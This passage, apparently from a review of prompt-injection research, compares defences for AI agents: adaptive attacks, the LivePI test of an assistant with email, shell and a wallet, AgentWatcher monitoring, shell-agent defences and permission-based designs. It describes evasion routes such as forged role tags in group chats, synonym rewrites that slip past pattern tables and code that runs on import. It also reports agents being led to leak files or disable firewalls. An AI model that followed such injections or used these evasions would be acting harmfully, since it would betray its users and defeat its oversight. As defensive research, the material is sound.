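Most of the figures so far come from fixed attacks. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks already used automated search to generate them, while tests of defences still relied mainly on handwritten templates. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed that results against fixed attacks may not hold once the attacker adapts to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to agents that read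 untrusted material.

The study tested seven defences, including Spotlighting, separate detectors and a model trained to ignore injections, and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack on each. With Qwen3-4B as the agent's model, these rates averaged 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive attacks, which software revised after observing the agent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two averages differed by 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against the defences that had done best against fixed attacks.

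This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of adapting the attacks. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but ran the adaptive attacks, which require far more resources, on 40 cases selected because they were vulnerable.

The same paper's argument is stronger than its figures. Each of the seven defences depends on some property of the retrieved text, such as its wording or its effect on a test prompt. The attacker writes that text, and can change the property while keeping the same goal until the defence no longer detects the attack. Pattern rules have the same weakness, as Munirathinam found by rewriting 20 attacks with synonyms missing from a public table. A learned detector has no table for attackers to read, so they need more attempts to find its gaps, but they can automate those attempts with software.

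He and colleagues therefore trained an agent to reason at each step about whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't edit. A second model generated the training attacks and earned a reward for strategies that earlier attacks hadn't used. Against six kinds of adaptive attack, the average success rate was 2.9 per cent on one model and 3.8 per cent on the other, and no kind succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time. However, the researchers tested their own defence, and an attacker with a different search method might succeed more often.

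### Two layers around a live assistant

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) combined pattern rules with a check on the agent's actions. They ran OpenClaw, an AI assistant with access to email, chat, files and a shell, on a real server with test accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Their 169 attacks had goals such as sending private files to a stranger or switching off the firewall. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded without the added defence for two of the five models tested.

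| Location of the instruction or code | Cases | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Email | 50 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| Local document | 50 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Linked code repository | 4 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 169 | 27.2 | 10.7 |

Every group-chat attack succeeded on all five models. OpenClaw labelled emails and files as tool results, but it gave messages from other group members the same role tag as messages from its owner. Attackers in the chat therefore did not need to imitate that tag.

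The defence's first layer searches the prompt for six families of patterns: orders to ignore earlier instructions, requests to reveal secrets or bypass policies, false claims of authority, attempts to send data out, instructions in hidden markup, and suspicious field names. The second layer runs before each tool call. It applies fixed rules based on the tool, its arguments, any pattern matches, and whether the agent has already accessed something sensitive. Each rule can allow the call, send it to a person or block it, and the strictest result applies. The researchers added seven rules for resources in this test, including the wallet, the firewall and the mailbox.

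With both layers, the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 46 to none. In a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the defence sent 8 of the agent's 899 tool calls to a person and blocked 1. These 9 interruptions affected at most about 7 per cent of the tasks.

Zhao and colleagues wrote the added rules for these particular attacks and warn against reading the result as general protection. They tested the defence on only one model. Interruptions were low partly because the added rules didn't cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks. The zero result also depends on a person refusing the calls sent for review. Because the results cover both layers together, they don't show how much the pattern matcher contributed. It was poorly suited to the repository attacks because the harmful code ran when the agent imported a package, so there was no written instruction to match.

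### Written rules applied by a model

Some distinctions are hard to write as patterns, such as whether an instruction in a document is necessary for the user's task. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, leave such distinctions to a language model with a list of written rules. The check has four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the action's tokens draw on each earlier token, show which parts of the retrieved material probably influenced it.
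3. The system keeps three passages of about 210 tokens each around the strongest points.
4. A monitor model receives these passages, the user's task, the proposed action and the rules. It writes a short explanation and a verdict, and copies out any injected instruction it finds.

Choosing passages by their influence means an instruction late in a long document can still reach the monitor, unlike with Akhi's 256-token limit. The passages can also start anywhere, so a fixed boundary is less likely to cut an instruction in half.

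On AgentDojo, two kinds of attack each succeeded 22 per cent of the time without a defence and at most 1 per cent of the time with AgentWatcher. AgentWatcher reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73 to 71 per cent. With PromptGuard, both kinds of attack still succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell to 40 per cent.

The paper calls AgentWatcher rule-based, but a model decides whether each rule applies, so it is a learned detector with editable instructions. A developer can add a rule in plain English, such as one that treats attempts to promote a product as injections. The choice of rules affects how many tasks the agent completes: when another model derived the rules from 100 training examples, the share of completed tasks fell to 65 per cent.

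Each check takes 8.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. The researchers suggest running it only before actions on a list of risky ones, such as shell commands or access to passwords. The system then depends on a fixed rule again, and an action missing from the list gets no check.

### Defences for agents that use a shell

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work entirely through shell commands. They placed attacks in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. They compared defences using 20 attacks, five models and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

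| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2 |
| Repeated instruction to follow only the user's task | 14.3 |
| Delimiters that label the source | 25.7 |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9 |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8 |
| Llama Guard | 44.0 |

These averages combine results from all the places where attacks appeared, so they can't show whether a defence works better on file names than on terminal output.

The most effective defence puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow nothing else, and repeats the reminder after every piece of outside material. With this defence, the task completion rate rose by 42 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 17 for Gemma 3 12B. For four of the five models, the defence was tested on only seven of the ten tasks, but those seven had the highest attack rates in the full benchmark, so easier tasks probably don't explain its lead. The use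 of fixed attacks is a more serious limitation. The imitated role tags in ChatInject got past similar reminders.

Paraphrasing is supposed to turn commands into neutral statements, but the rewriting model had to leave code, file paths and structured data unchanged. This assumes that commands appear in ordinary prose, so an instruction in a configuration value could survive. With paraphrasing, attack success even rose slightly on two models. The two guards did slightly worse than paraphrasing, which may be because they were trained to recognise unsafe conversations but were used on files and terminal output.

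Training the agent's own model helped more. In a separate test, the SecAlign method reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 11.5 per cent on a small Llama model and from 29.6 to 7.8 per cent on a larger one.

All of these rates come from a judge based on GPT-4o-mini. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, it missed 24 of the 60 runs where people found that the agent had followed an injection. The large differences between defences are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

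### Limits on what an agent may do

A system can also limit the harm from an injection without recognising it. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the total of the latest invoice to Alice. In CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, one model receives only this request and writes a plan to find the invoice, read the total and send it to Alice. Another model reads the invoice but can't call tools. A program carries out the plan and records where each value came from, so it can enforce policies. Wang and colleagues' AgentWatcher paper describes one such policy, which requires an email's recipients to come from the user. An instruction in the invoice can't add a step or change the recipient, whether it is in white text, an image or a foreign language.

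Other designs include Progent, which applies permissions to individual tool calls, and Fides, which labels data by whether its source is trusted and prevents untrusted data from triggering powerful actions.

An attacker can still influence the values that pass through an approved plan. The invoice could give a false total, which would still go to Alice, the recipient the user intended. The AgentWatcher paper gives the example of an email that goes to the right person but contains a phishing advertisement. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Progent stopped nearly all attacks that tried to switch tools. It did little against attacks that changed a value, a condition or a calculation, because the resulting tool calls looked legitimate.

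These designs also reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete. If a user asks an agent to follow the setup steps in a README file, nobody can write the full plan before the agent has read the file. The survey judged 34 of the 41 defences unable to handle such tasks on their own. On a benchmark of these tasks, Progent completed less than 30 per cent even without an attack.

Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to shell commands. The table shows the percentage of user tasks that agents completed while under attack.

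| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71.5 | 25.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.0 | 17.0 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.5 | 43.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 6.0 | 25.0 |

Neither defence clearly reduced attack success on any model. On a fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attack success rose from 6.5 to 27.1 per cent with Progent.

These poor results don't show that the original designs fail. Progent expects structured tool calls, in which an email's recipient has its own field. A shell command can combine several programs, files and destinations in one line, so the researchers had to break it into parts and infer what each part did. ShellPlan, which parses a command once and runs only the approved plan, suits shell commands better.

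The scoring may also understate how well permission checks work. The judge could count an agent as compromised if it tried to follow an injection, even if the defence blocked the attempt. LivePI counted an attack only if it achieved its goal, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

Permission-based designs also make format assumptions. They need tool calls whose arguments a program can identify and a correct label for the source of each message. If such a system received OpenClaw's group messages labelled as the owner's, it would treat a stranger's request as the user's plan. These designs also assume that an approved tool does only what its description says, which isn't true of a package that runs hidden code when the agent imports it.

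### Rates that laboratories report

AI companies now publish the results of prompt injection tests on their own models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic describes injection resistance as the area of agent safety that improved most.

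OpenAI reports separate rates for direct attacks, which come from the user, and indirect ones, which come from material the agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks by an automated attacker succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol and, against the other two versions, 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna. OpenAI has since released newer models.

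The two companies used different tests, so their figures can't be used to rank the models. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of about 2 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. In LivePI, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 50 attacks in local documents but none of the 15 in group chats.

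Even a low attack success rate matters for an agent that reads many pages. If an agent reads 1,000 pages a day, one of which contains an injection, and 3.77 per cent of injections succeed, it will follow one about every 27 days. A separate detector that catches 95 per cent of attacks would extend this to about 530 days if the detector and the agent failed independently. But an attacker who could test against both would look for attacks that get past both, so the real interval could be much shorter. At a false-positive rate of 1.35 per cent, the detector would also flag about 13 clean pages a day.
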